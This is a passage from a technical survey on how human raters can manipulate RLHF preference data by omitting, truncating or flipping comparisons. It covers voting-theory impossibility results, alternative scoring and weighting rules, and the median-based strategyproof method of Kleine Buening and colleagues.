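| Llama 3 (Meta) | Pairs of similar quality deleted before DPO |
| *CMI-RewardBench (2026)*, for music | Ties left out of the reward model's pre-training |
| *PrefMoE (2026)*, for learning control tasks | Half credit, as a label of 0.5 |
| *Reward Lightning*, for video | Modelled as a third outcome |

Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on the company's language model, describes both discarding ties and labelling them. The company left out ties when it built preference pairs from raters' scores, and it used those pairs to train both the language model and the reward model. In the last stage of reward-model training, on about 350,000 high-quality examples, it instead gave tied pairs from its most trusted data a label of 0.5. A rater's false tie would therefore be dropped when the pairs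 were built, but in the last stage it would train the reward model to give the two responses closer scores.

These choices are hard to reverse. Researchers cannot fit a tie model to a dataset released without its ties, and a zero in the HelpSteer data means only that a panel was split.

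## Scoring and weighting rules that remove the gain from omission

The rules discussed so far were designed for complete answers and need a convention for handling blanks. Some researchers instead assume that voters compare only some of the pairs, and look for rules that give voters no reason to omit a comparison they could have made. Such rules exist, but under each one voters can still gain from some other kind of misreport.

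### Why no pairwise rule prevents every misreport

Vaish, Misra and colleagues (2016), in *On the Computational Hardness of Manipulating Pairwise Voting Rules*, study rules that pick a single winner from any set of comparisons, including incomplete or circular ones. They prove that with at least three alternatives and two voters, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting under every such rule in which each alternative can win.

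The proof assumes that nobody can gain and derives a contradiction. With three alternatives, suppose every voter reports the same cycle, with C over B, B over A and A over C, and the rule picks A (if it picks another, we can rename them). The voters then switch one at a time to the ranking B, A, C. If a switch made B win, that voter would have gained, because the cycle puts B over A. If a switch made C win, a voter whose true ranking is B, A, C could gain by reporting the cycle, which brings A back. So A must still win when every voter ranks B first.

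But some set of reports makes B win. If the voters switch one at a time to ballots with B on top, B must keep winning, since otherwise the voter who just switched would do better to switch back. For the same reason, B must keep winning as they then switch to the exact ranking B, A, C. Both A and B would then have to win on the same ballots, which is impossible.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers complete rankings, makes an exception for a dictatorship, where one voter's ballot decides everything. The present theorem has no such exception because a dictator with circular preferences always prefers some other alternative to the winner. It therefore relies partly on circular preferences, which many raters may not have. For consistent raters, the older theorem still rules out every non-dictatorial rule.

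The result also applies to which answer a reward model scores highest, provided that the model is fitted deterministically. A lottery such as random dictatorship avoids the result but lowers total welfare. The theorem doesn't identify which misreport benefits the rater. It could be a false preference or a blank.

### Limiting which pairs a rater may judge

A developer controls which pairs each rater sees, and this affects what the rater can achieve. Vaish and colleagues illustrate this with the pairwise Borda count, which adds up each answer's share of the judgements made on each pair. This is equivalent to deleting the blanks and weighting every pair equally. In their example, A and B are tied at one vote each, A leads C by 2 to 1, and everyone who compared B with C prefers B. A fourth voter, who likes A best, then arrives.

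| What the fourth voter judges | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7/6 | 3/2 | 1/3 |
| A against B, and A against C | 17/12 | 4/3 | 1/4 |
| Only A against C | 5/4 | 3/2 | 1/4 |

The fourth voter can make A win by voting for it in both pairs that include A. If the voter is allowed to judge only A against C, B wins whatever the voter does.

This is less promising in the 100-rater example. The developer could decide not to show B against C to the 48 raters who rank A first, so that they have nothing to withhold. The other 52 would then decide the pair by 40 to 12 for C, exactly as if all 48 had truncated. Assigning each rater one pair at random doesn't help much either. Roughly 33 raters would judge B against C, including about 16 of the 48. If their votes split as they do among all 100, three blanks would put A first under half credit. But with so few raters, chance would often matter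 more than the blanks.

Developers also choose pairs for reasons unrelated to strategy. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that, with an almost unlimited budget, a selection method based on Borda and Copeland scores gives better rankings and more stable reward estimates than random pairs. Choosing pairs this way gives up the uniform sampling that the Borda theorem requires, so blanks may have different effects from those calculated for equal numbers of judgements.

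A restriction can also make a profitable ballot harder to find. Vaish and colleagues ask whether a computer can always quickly find a winning ballot for one manipulator who knows all the other votes. "Hard" in the table means NP-complete, so no known method is quick in every case.

| What the manipulator must do | Pairwise Borda | Copeland, with ties worth half |
|---|---|---|
| Judge every permitted pair, with no cycles | Easy | Easy |
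| Judge every permitted pair, cycles allowed | Hard | Hard |
| May skip pairs | Hard | Easy |

These results hold when the permitted pairs include all pairs or form a sufficiently complex pattern. If each alternative appears in at most two permitted pairs, or the pairs form a tree, every case is easy.

Permission to skip has opposite effects on Copeland with half points and pairwise Borda. Vaish and colleagues explain this by comparing voting to a sports league. Computing whether a team can still finish first is easy if a draw is worth exactly half a win, and hard under football's three points for a win and one for a draw. Under Copeland, a manipulator facing a tied pair can raise one side's score by half a point, lower it by half a point, or skip and leave it unchanged, so a skip acts like a draw worth half a win. Under pairwise Borda, adding a vote to a pair that stands at 1 to 2 changes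 the first alternative's share by +1/6 or −1/12. A skip leaves the share unchanged, and zero is not halfway between those two changes.

The difficulty of computing a manipulation offers little protection in practice. With three answers there are only 27 possible ballots, so a manipulator can try them all. With nine answers there are 36 pairs and about 150 quadrillion ballots, too many to try one by one, but hardness concerns the worst case. Narodytska and Walsh (2014), in *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting*, computed the best strategies for groups of manipulators submitting rankings under two versions of Borda, using votes drawn from real elections, sports results and a sushi survey. Among the problems solved within 1,000 seconds, average times ranged from under a second to about a minute and a half. A rater can also leave blank the pairs that help a favourite's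 closest rival, which requires no computation.

### Scoring answers so that a blank gains nothing

Kruger and Terzopoulou (2020), in *Strategic Manipulation with Incomplete Preferences*, distinguish omission and flipping from addition, in which a rater with no preference between two options reports one anyway. They compare the three to breaking a witness's oath to tell the truth (flipping), the whole truth (omission) and nothing but the truth (addition).

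Positional scoring rules convert each rater's comparisons into points for the answers and add up the points over all raters. Giving both answers half credit for a blank is such a rule, but deleting blanks is not, because the effect of one judgement then depends on how many other raters judged the pair.

A positional scoring rule is immune to a kind of misreport if and only if no report of that kind increases an answer's lead over one the rater likes less. For every pair in which the rater truly prefers x to y, and every permitted report,

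$$s_{\text{truth}}(x) - s_{\text{truth}}(y) \;\ge\; s_{\text{report}}(x) - s_{\text{report}}(y)$$

where s is the number of points the ballot gives an answer. Because the points add up, the test also covers any number of raters who share a preference and act together.

Cumulative scoring passes the test for omission. An answer that the rater puts above nothing gets 0 points. Any other answer gets one point plus the points of every answer the rater puts it above. Stepwise scoring passes for both addition and flipping. It puts each answer one point above any answer it beats, except that answers connected in a loop, whatever the direction of the comparisons, all get the same score. For a rater whose true ranking is A, B, C, the points are:

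| Rule (points for A, B, C) | Honest | B against C blank | B against C flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half credit | 2, 1, 0 | 2, ½, ½ | 2, 0, 1 |
| Cumulative | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 1 |
| Stepwise | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Under half credit, the blank increases A's lead over B from 1 to 1.5. Under cumulative scoring, that lead stays at 1 and A's lead over C shrinks. If all 48 raters truncate, the totals are 60 for A, 64 for B and 80 for C, so C, the truncators' last choice, wins. B still wins if fewer than 32 raters truncate.

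Cumulative scoring rewards addition. A rater who likes A best and has no opinion about B and C gives the three answers 1, 0 and 0 points. If the rater pretends to prefer C to B, the points become 2, 0 and 1, which doubles A's lead over B. Flipping is also as effective as under the ordinary Borda count, so five raters who reverse B and C still make A finish first.

Stepwise scoring makes flipping pointless because a ballot with all three pairs answered has no influence. Such a ballot creates a loop, so the rule gives A, B and C the same score. If all 100 raters answer honestly, the result is a three-way tie. If the 48 instead leave B against C blank, A gets 48 points and wins. The rule therefore rewards omission, which is a problem for a developer who wants complete data.

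Kruger and Terzopoulou prove that the only positional scoring rule immune to both omission and flipping is the trivial rule, which always declares a tie among all the answers. The trivial rule is also the only one immune to both omission and addition.

If a scoring rule is immune to both omission and flipping, ballots have no influence. An empty ballot gives every answer the same score, so immunity to omission means that a ballot can never give an answer fewer points than one ranked below it. Suppose the ranking A, B, C gives A a lead of δ over B and B a lead of ε over C. A rater who flips A and B increases B's lead over C from ε to δ + ε, so δ must be zero. A rater whose true ranking is B, A, C can then flip A and C, which increases B's lead over A from zero to ε, so ε must also be zero. Complete rankings therefore have no influence. If an incomplete ballot had any, a rater with a complete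 ranking could gain by submitting only the comparisons on that ballot.

Under the conditions of the Borda theorem, a reward model with half credit is a positional scoring rule, so the impossibility result applies to it. Kruger and Terzopoulou leave open whether rules outside this family can do better. Majority labels are outside it, but they don't entirely remove the gain from omission, since 21 truncators were able to force a draw earlier.

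Cumulative scoring also loses its immunity when raters can't report all their preferences. Suppose each rater sees only one pair, and one of the 48 is shown B against C. A gets no point either way, but an honest answer gives B one, so skipping helps A against B. Cumulative scoring could therefore protect a project like InstructGPT, where raters ranked all the sampled answers to a prompt, but not one that shows each rater a single pair per prompt.

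### Rankings that stop after the favourites

When raters rank several answers at once, the usual form of omission is truncation. Narodytska and Walsh describe three ways of adapting the Borda count to it. The unranked answers can get no points or share the remaining points equally, or the rule can reduce the points of the ranked answers as well. The Irish Green Party does the last of these with the modified Borda count, which gives a voter's top choice k points if the voter ranks only k candidates.

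Kamwa (2021), in *To what extent does the model of processing sincere incomplete rankings affect…*, considers another option, which gives each unranked candidate the points for the next place on the ballot. He proves that truncation then never pays under any scoring rule that chooses the winner in one round. In the 100-rater example, the options compare as follows:

| Treatment of unranked answers | Points if a rater names only A (A, B, C) | Truncators needed to put A first | Winner if all 48 truncate |
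|---|---|---|---|
| No points | 2, 0, 0 | 5 | A |
| Equal share of what remains | 2, ½, ½ | 9 | A |
| Points for the next place | 2, 1, 1 | Impossible | C |
| Modified Borda count | 1, 0, 0 | Impossible | C |

The last two always agree under Borda because they differ only by a number that each ballot adds to every answer's score. This fits a finding in *Scoring Rules, Ballot Truncation, and the Truncation Paradox* that the modified Borda count is immune to truncation.

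Giving unranked answers no points is the option most vulnerable to truncation, because leaving B unranked then hurts it as much as a flip would, without the risk of helping C. Narodytska and Walsh cite a historical account that the French Academy gave up the Borda count partly because members had learned to truncate their lists.

The immune options carry over to a reward model with a small change to the training labels. Suppose a rater names only a favourite among K answers. The developer labels the favourite's comparisons with the others p instead of 1, and labels every comparison among the others one half. The favourite's lead over each other answer in total win share is then

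$$(K-1)\,p - \left[(1-p) + \tfrac{K-2}{2}\right] = K\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

For this lead to be 1, as it is between neighbours in a complete ranking, p must be ½ + 1/K, which is 0.83 with three answers and 0.61 with nine. If every pair has the same number of judgements, the fitted scores rank the answers in the same order as the modified Borda count.

This heavily discounts the ballot of a rater who honestly has no view on the other eight answers. It would also affect many people. Narodytska and Walsh note that in Dublin North in the 1992 Irish general election, only 8.3% of voters ranked all 12 candidates, and the median voter ranked four. In the 100-rater example, if the 48 raters are truly indifferent between B and C, these immune rules choose C, although 60 raters prefer A to C.

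A developer could instead require complete rankings. Tasmania has a similar rule for its parliamentary elections, where voters must rank at least three candidates if four or more are standing. But a rater who must compare B with C can still report the opposite of their true preference, and under half credit this shifts the score twice as much as leaving the comparison blank.

Methods that select a Condorcet winner can also make truncation attractive. In *Complexity of Manipulation in Elections with Top-truncated Ballots*, Menon and Larson (2015) study a version of Minimax that scores each candidate by the number of voters who prefer it to its strongest rival, and elects the highest scorer. They prove that if a group of voters can elect its favourite by any plan, it can also do so by naming only that favourite. A successful plan is therefore easy to find when voters may truncate, but finding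 one is NP-complete when they must rank every candidate, with four candidates and voters of unequal weight.

In the 100-rater example, A scores 48, B scores 52 and C scores 40 under this version. Each blank on B against C removes a supporter of B, so 13 blanks are enough to put A first. Under margins it takes 25 blanks, and under winning votes no number of blanks is enough.

Majority labels give a similar result in an example from Narodytska and Walsh. Three voters rank four candidates A > B > C > D, B > C > A > D, and D > C > A > B. A fourth voter wants D to win. If the fourth voter names only D, then D ties with each rival, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so all four candidates have equal Copeland scores. If the fourth voter submits a complete ballot, one of the others always wins. A reward model that counts tied pairs as half a win would give all four the same score, so training would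 not change the system's behaviour.

Some rules do not reward truncation. Narodytska and Walsh prove that under the single transferable vote, which eliminates candidates one by one, a group of voters can achieve every outcome with complete ballots that it can achieve with partial ones. Reward models do not eliminate answers this way, so the result does not apply to them directly.

### Weighting raters by how many pairs they answer

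Another approach leaves each judgement unchanged but weights it. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight* (2019), study rules where the weight of a judgement depends only on how many pairs the rater compared. The winner is the alternative whose supporting judgements have the largest total weight. If everyone answers every pair, all judgements have the same weight and the result is the Borda count.

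Two reasonable principles lead to incompatible weights. The first is that if two alternatives, A and B, are compared only with each other, and more raters prefer B to A than the reverse, the rule should not rank A above B. This requires weights that do not vary with ballot length. Suppose that just over half the raters prefer B to A and that their ballots differ in length from the other raters' ballots. If the minority's judgements had even slightly more weight, the rule would rank A above B in a large enough electorate with a small enough majority.

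The other principle, called splitting, is meant to discourage pacts. Suppose ten raters each hold a preference on a different pair, and agree that each will report all ten judgements. If the preferences are compatible, this should not change the outcome. But each judgement now counts ten times at the weight of a ten-pair ballot, instead of once at the weight of a one-pair ballot. These totals are equal only if a ballot's weight is inversely proportional to its number of pairs, so that each rater has one vote divided equally among their judgements. No weights satisfy the principle for pacts among raters with ballots of different sizes.

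Weighting each judgement by the inverse of the number of pairs its rater answered increases the gain from selective omission. In the 100-rater example, each judgement counts 1/3 if the rater answers all three pairs and 1/2 if the rater leaves B against C blank.

| Weights | Honest totals (A, B, C) | Totals if all 48 truncate | Truncators needed to put A first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 108, 112, 80 | 108, 64, 80 | 5 |
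| Inverse to ballot size | 36, 37.3, 26.7 | 52, 21.3, 26.7 | 3 |

Under inverse weights, a rater who skips a comparison takes a vote from B and moves their weight to the two comparisons that favour A. To remove the gain from truncation for a rater with a complete ranking, a judgement on a two-pair ballot must count at most half as much as one on a three-pair ballot. Such weights rise with the size of the ballot, so they violate both principles.

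The usual reward-model loss gives every recorded judgement the same weight. Unlike Terzopoulou and Endriss's constant-weight rule, the fit accounts for how many judgements each pair received. When all 48 raters truncate and the developer deletes the blanks, A and C get nearly equal scores, as before. If the developer also applies inverse weights, the best Bradley–Terry fit puts A about 0.39 above C and 0.68 above B, so truncation clearly succeeds.

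Developers might still have good reasons to use inverse weights. With constant weights, a rater who submits 1,000 comparisons counts a hundred times as much as one who submits ten, so a few prolific raters could dominate. Inverse weights prevent this, but they give a rater who cares about one topic a reason to answer only the comparisons about it. They also break a condition of Wojtowicz and colleagues' strategyproof method, which requires weights to be fixed before raters report.

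The choice of weighting may matter little when nobody skips strategically. Ghafouri and colleagues calculated one of their summary measures twice, counting each case equally and then each annotator equally, and the results differed by less than one point in every category. This check did not involve a trained reward model. Coyne notes that RLHF projects combine raters' judgements in very different ways, and that their technical reports often don't fully justify the method they chose.

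### Staying away altogether

The most extreme omission is to submit nothing. A rule satisfies *participation* if no rater gets a better result by abstaining than by voting honestly. Voting theorists call a violation the no-show paradox. Positional scoring rules satisfy participation as long as every ballot gives each answer at least as many points as any answer the rater likes less, so the Borda count and half credit both satisfy it.

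Condorcet methods generally don't remove the gain from omission. In 1988 Hervé Moulin proved that, with at least four alternatives and 25 voters, no rule that always elects a Condorcet winner can satisfy participation, the requirement that a voter never gains by abstaining. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, reduced the number of voters to 12 and showed that it can go no lower. They encoded the problem as a logical formula and had a solver search for a rule that satisfied it. For four alternatives and up to 11 voters, the solver found one, a table of more than 1.2 million cases.

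| Condorcet rules with four alternatives | Participation possible up to | Impossible from |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule with one winner | 11 voters | 12 voters |
| Any rule that gives each alternative a probability | 11 | 12 |
| Any rule with tied winners, if voters judge a tie by its best member | 16 | 17 |
| Any rule with tied winners, if voters judge a tie by its worst member | 13 | 14 |
| Minimax, however it breaks ties | 6 | 7 |
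| Kemeny's rule, however it breaks ties | 3 | 4 |

Kemeny's rule picks the top of the ranking that agrees with the most individual judgements. The impossibility results also hold with more than four alternatives.

One step of the proof for 12 voters shows how the conflict arises. Two voters rank A, B, D, C; two rank D, C, A, B; three rank B, D, C, A; and three rank C, A, B, D. By symmetry, it is enough to consider a rule that picks A or B. If two voters with the ranking A, B, C, D join, the winner must still be A or B, or they would have done better to stay away. If the winner is A, then A must still win after two of the voters who rank A last leave, since otherwise they would have gained by leaving. A must also win after a voter with the ranking A, C, D, B joins. But C then beats each of the others by 6 to 5, so a Condorcet rule must elect C. If the winner was B, a similar sequence of arrivals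 and departures also ends in a contradiction.

Three to five raters who each rank four answers could use Minimax with suitable tie-breaking, and no rater would gain by abstaining. This result assumes complete rankings and does not cover raters who take part but leave some pairs blank.

With three alternatives, Moulin showed that Minimax satisfies participation for any number of voters if it breaks ties in a fixed order. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, prove that any Condorcet rule that satisfies participation, and gives the same result when every voter is duplicated, must choose from among the Minimax winners. Minimax can still reward truncation, however. In the 100-rater example, when 25 raters leave B against C blank, A comes first under Minimax with margins, but if the same raters stay away altogether, C beats both A and B.

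Majority labels can leave a gain from omission even with three answers. Suppose B leads A by at least three votes, A leads C, and C leads B by one. The labels form a cycle, so the reward model scores all three answers equally. If a rater who ranks A first, B second and C third then joins, B and C tie, their label disappears, and the remaining labels put B first. The rater would have done better to abstain if the system initially produces the three answers equally often and the rater values B less than half as much as A, counting C as zero.

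A pooled reward model can have the same problem when its pairs have unequal numbers of judgements. Suppose 100 raters have compared A with B and split evenly, and 100 have compared A with C and prefer A by 55 to 45. Only four have compared B with C, and they split 2 to 2. If the developer weights every pair equally, A's win shares sum to 1.05 and B's to 1.00. A new rater who ranks A, B, C then answers all three pairs honestly. These answers raise B's share against C from 0.50 to 0.60 and move the other shares by less than 0.01. B's total is now 1.10 and A's is 1.06, so B leads even though the rater prefers A. A would have stayed ahead if the rater had stayed away or skipped B against C. The usual loss, which weights every judgement equally, avoids the reversal here because the pair with only five judgements has little influence on the fit.

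## Estimating each rater's preferences separately and taking the median

The methods described so far combine raters' judgements directly, pair by pair or ballot by ballot. A developer can instead estimate what each rater wants and then combine the estimates. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists explicit modelling of raters' differences among the defences against manipulation, because an attacker then has no single average to exploit. But *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods of this kind can still be manipulated. It proposes taking the median of the raters' estimated preferences. The paper is purely theoretical.

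### Raters who label by false preferences

In their setting, k raters each judge n pairs that the developer has fixed in advance. As in the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, each rater has a weight for each of an answer's d features, and the rater's reward for the answer is the weighted sum of those features. The rater's labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with those rewards. A rater's utility is the average reward, under the rater's true weights, of the answers the trained system produces. Social welfare is the average utility of all raters.

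A strategic rater picks false weights and labels every pair as a person with those weights would. Here, a method is strategyproof if no false weights give a rater higher expected utility than the true ones, and ε-strategyproof if a rater can gain at most ε by using false weights. This definition covers only false weights, not a rater who sees which label chance has produced and then reverses it. Kleine Buening and colleagues excluded such reversals to keep manipulation separate from correcting slips. Their raters also cannot report ties or leave pairs blank.

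Their simplest example has two raters with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two answers, X with features (½, ½) and Y with features (¾, 0). The developer estimates both raters' weights perfectly and picks the answer with the higher total reward.

| Rater 1 reports | Total for X | Total for Y | Answer chosen | True utility of rater 1 | True utility of rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the truth | 1 | ¾ | X | ½ | ½ |
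| (1, −1) | ½ | ¾ | Y | ¾ | 0 |

An honest rater 1 would choose Y over X 56% of the time, and the false weights raise this to 68%, so rater 1 only exaggerates a real preference on this pair. Rater 1 lies about the second feature, pretending to dislike it when they do not care about it.

Rater 1 can use the same report to manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the utility of the worst-off rater. If rater 2's weights are (½, ½), honest reports lead to X, which gives both raters a utility of ½. If rater 1 instead reports (1, −1), X appears to give that rater zero utility, so the method picks Y.

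One strategic rater can also destroy nearly all the welfare. Suppose ten raters put a weight of 0.1 on the first feature and an eleventh puts a weight of 1 on the second. X has almost 1 unit of the first feature, and Y has 0.01 of the second and almost 1 of a third feature that nobody cares about. If everyone reports honestly, the method chooses X, with a total reward of about 1. If the eleventh rater instead claims to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 1, Y's reported total comes out just above X's. The method then chooses Y, and the true total falls to 0.01, all of it going to the eleventh rater. One rater can outweigh the other ten only because each of them cares a tenth as much as the method allows a rater to claim.

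### What strategyproofness costs in the worst case

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, every strategyproof method sometimes achieves no more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, however much data the developer collects. With 100 raters, that is at most 1%.

The proof turns any election into a training problem with one prompt. Each candidate becomes an answer with its own feature. A voter's reward is 1 for their favourite, just under 1 for their second choice and almost 0 for the rest. A strategyproof training method would then be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule either always picks the same voter's favourite or only picks from the same two candidates.

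Suppose the rule follows one voter, whose favourite is everyone else's last choice and whose second choice is everyone else's favourite. The rule picks that voter's favourite, which has an average utility of 1/k, while the second choice would have given nearly 1. A rule that can pick only from two candidates does at least as badly when everyone values both at almost nothing.

Lotteries do not help in the worst case. A strategyproof lottery must be a mixture of rules of these two kinds. If every voter has a different favourite and they all share a second choice, choosing a random voter's favourite gives an average utility of about 1/k, while the shared second choice would give nearly 1.

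These elections are extreme, and the loss on real preferences may be much smaller, as it was for the random dictatorship that Wojtowicz and colleagues tested. But the theorem shows that a developer who wants both honesty and high welfare in every case must make some assumption about the problem.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that the system can be trained so that the average features of its answers reach any point in a box, so it can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The two-answer example violates this assumption, because more of the first feature means less of the second. If the system could also produce an answer with features (¾, ½), both raters would prefer it and their interests would not conflict.

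They call their method the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, after the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make a rater's labels most probable. It has four steps:

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to each rater's labels separately.
2. Build a confidence set around each rater's estimated weights, which contains the true weights with high probability. The set is narrow for features that varied a lot in the rater's pairs and wide for the others.
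3. Pick one candidate from each rater's set and take the median of each weight across raters. Doing this for all possible picks gives a set 𝒞 of plausible medians.
4. For each system that training could produce, find its average reward under the least favourable median in 𝒞, and choose the system for which this is highest.

In symbols, with s for the prompt, π for a system and φ for the features of its answer, the method chooses

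$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\theta \in \mathcal{C}}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[\theta^\top \phi(s, \pi(s))\big]$$

Taking the minimum is the pessimistic part. It discourages answers that look good only because the data on them are thin.

Taking the median removes the gain from lying. Suppose first that the developer knows the reported weights exactly. The features are independent, so the best system sets each feature to its maximum if its median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. If three raters have weights of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.9 on length, the median is 0.1 and the answers are long. The third rater wants short answers, but reporting −5 would not change the median because −0.9 is already below it. Using the average, −0.2, would make the answers short, but then the first rater could make them long by reporting 0.9.

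For an odd number of raters, the method takes a majority vote on the direction of each feature. For an even number, the developer must consistently use either the lower or the higher of the two middle values. Averaging them would again give raters a reason to exaggerate. For example, if two raters have weights of 1 and −2, the average is −0.5, and the first rater could make it positive by reporting 3.

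Real labels are noisy, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. If a rater slightly prefers long answers, their honest labels may leave the sign of their weight on length in doubt, so they can gain by choosing long answers more consistently. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that if a rater has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, that strategy never reverses the sign of a weight, though it may involve exaggerating the weight. Their welfare bound still holds when raters exaggerate in this way.

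### Why every feature needs coverage

With probability at least 1 − δ, rater i's gain from misreporting is at most

$$c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \kappa_i = \max_{\pi} \Big\| \mathbb{E}_s[\phi(s,\pi(s))] \Big\|_{\Sigma_i^{-1}}$$

Here c is a constant and Σᵢ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the rater's pairs, where x is the difference between the two answers' features. κᵢ measures how poorly these pairs cover the features that a system might use. Suppose length is the only feature and runs from −1 to 1. A share p of the rater's pairs compare an answer of length 1 with one of length −1, and the rest compare answers of equal length. Then Σᵢ is 4p and κᵢ is 1/(2√p), so the bound shrinks as the number of pairs that differ in length, pn, grows. A thousand comparisons of which ten differ in length therefore give the same bound as ten comparisons that all differ in length.

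The incentive bound requires good data on every system, because a rater could submit any weights and the other raters' labels could lead to any result. Guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset usually require good data only on the best system. If honesty has to be best only when everyone else is honest, the data need to cover only the system that honest reports lead to. The same results hold for tasks with several steps, where raters compare whole sequences of actions.

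The welfare bound has two terms. When raters report honestly, the loss compared with the best system is at most

$$c\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; c\,k\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\max_i \Big\| \mathbb{E}_s[\phi(s,\pi^*(s))] \Big\|_{\Sigma_i^{-1}}$$

where π* is the best system. The term with k in the denominator is the cost of using the median instead of the average. The other term is estimation error, and the number of raters multiplies it. If a developer doubles the number of raters, each must judge about four times as many pairs to keep the estimation error the same, which is eight times as many comparisons in total. This is probably too pessimistic. If every rater's estimate of a weight is off by at most some amount, the median is off by at most that amount too, however many raters there are.

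The other term has a more serious problem. It relies on a lemma that the median of the raters' weights approaches the average as the number of raters grows, for any distribution without heavy tails. This holds for symmetric distributions but not in general. If 60% of raters have a weight of 0.1 on length and 40% have a weight of −0.5, the average is −0.14, but the median stays at about 0.1 however many raters take part. The method then produces long answers, with an average utility of −0.14, when short ones would give 0.14. It therefore converges to the best system only if the median and the average also have the same sign for each feature. This condition can fail when a majority has weak preferences and a minority has strong opposing ones, as in the worst case for a random dictatorship.

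### What skipping does to the guarantee

Kleine Buening and colleagues note that a rater cannot influence κᵢ, because it depends on the pairs and not on the labels. This holds only if every rater answers every assigned pair, since a rater who may skip pairs can choose which features their data cover. The paper does not analyze skipping, so the effects of skipping are inferences from its model and proofs.

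Raters can sometimes get the same effect by leaving comparisons blank as by giving false labels. In the two-rater example, rater 1 does not care about the second feature, so when two answers differ by one unit only in that feature, rater 1 picks each half the time. Suppose the rater leaves blank 63% of the comparisons in which they would have picked the answer with more of the feature. The remaining labels favour the other answer by 73 to 27, as a weight of −1 would produce. By leaving blanks at suitable rates on other pairs too, rater 1 can appear to have the weights (1, −1) without giving a false label. This requires noisy labels, since a rater who always gives the same answer on a pair can only remove the pair. But under a method that averages the estimated weights, a noisy rater with enough comparisons can gain as much by omission as by lying.

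The median blocks this route, because a rater gains nothing from false weights when the developer can estimate them well. Skipping can still leave a weight undetermined. If a rater skips every pair that differs in length, their confidence set includes both positive and negative weights on length. The pessimistic step then pushes length up only if more than half of all raters clearly want longer answers, and down only if more than half clearly want shorter ones. Otherwise it leaves length in the middle. The rule that kept a label only if most assigned raters backed it worked similarly.

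Suppose 60 of 100 raters want longer answers and 40 want shorter ones. If 48 of the 60 skip the comparisons about length, only 12 show a clear preference for longer answers, and the system favors neither longer nor shorter answers. The 48 are worse off on length and gain nothing on other features, because the features are independent.

The incentive bound therefore seems to hold when raters skip pairs. According to the proof, no confidence set can serve a rater better than direct knowledge of the rater's true weights, and honest answers to all assigned pairs fall short of that by at most the bound. Skipping some pairs produces another confidence set, so it can gain a rater at most the same amount. However, the argument treats each feature separately and is less secure when errors in different features are linked.

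Raters who leave blanks for honest reasons lose more of the protection, because their remaining pairs cover fewer features and they have more to gain by exaggerating the answers they do give. The welfare bound also weakens, since it depends on the rater with the worst coverage. One rater who skips every pair on some feature can make the bound useless, although the system itself changes only if that rater's vote on the feature was decisive.

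Two raters can both gain by agreeing to skip the pairs on which they would oppose each other. The definition does not rule this out because it concerns one rater at a time. Suppose three raters have weights (3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−1, −1), and each feature can range from −1 to 1. If all are honest, both medians are negative, so both features go to −1 and raters 1 and 2 each get −2. If rater 1 skips the pairs about the second feature and rater 2 skips those about the first, neither feature has a clear majority, and both stay at 0. Raters 1 and 2 then get 0, while rater 3 falls from 2 to 0. Total utility rises from −2 to 0. It was lower when all were honest because the median does not reflect how strongly raters 1 and 2 care.

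### When answers compete for one prompt

The box assumption fails in the 100-rater example because the system has only one prompt to answer, so producing A more often means producing B or C less often. A developer could still fit scores for each rater and take the median score of each answer, but the Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between scores. The developer therefore has to set one answer's score to zero for every rater, and the choice of answer affects the result.

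Suppose each rater scores their favourite one point above their second choice and two points above their last. Averaging the scores gives the honest Borda totals from before, with B first. The medians give the following results, where a truncating rater appears to score B and C equally:

| Answer with its score fixed at zero | Honest result | All 48 truncate |
|---|---|---|
| A | B first | B first |
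| B | B first | B and C tie |
| C | A and B tie | A first |

If the developer fixes C's score at zero, truncation works if at least eleven of the 48 raters do it, because it lowers B's median from 1 to 0 and leaves A's at 1. The median therefore does not always protect against truncation when answers compete directly.

### The median against the average

The best argument for the median comes from research on a different kind of preference. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, 2026) studies agents who each have an ideal point and want the outcome as close to it as possible, as when a town decides where to build a facility. For three or more agents, Jia proves that taking the median of each coordinate has the best worst-case performance among strategyproof rules that treat all agents alike. The total distance from the agents' ideal points to the outcome is at most about 1.55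 times the minimum. Rules that treat agents differently can do better in small groups. With four agents in three or more dimensions, counting one agent twice lowers the worst-case ratio from at least 1.49 to 1.41, but this advantage disappears as the group grows.

Jia also shows that the dependence on coordinates is hard to avoid. Under a few further conditions, such as that one dissenter cannot overturn what everyone else agrees on, every strategyproof rule that treats agents alike uses a fixed set of perpendicular axes and picks the value at a fixed rank along each.

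These results do not remove the 1/k bound, because the raters in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model want as much or as little of each feature as possible, and some can care about it far more than others. An average reflects those differences, so it rewards raters who exaggerate how much they care.

A single rater can also have a large influence on the median. If 50 raters want longer answers and 50 want shorter ones, one more rater decides between the two extremes. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) proves that when voters score only some of the alternatives, neither the weighted average nor the median keeps one voter's effect on the result within a fixed limit.

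### Keeping raters from choosing their own coverage

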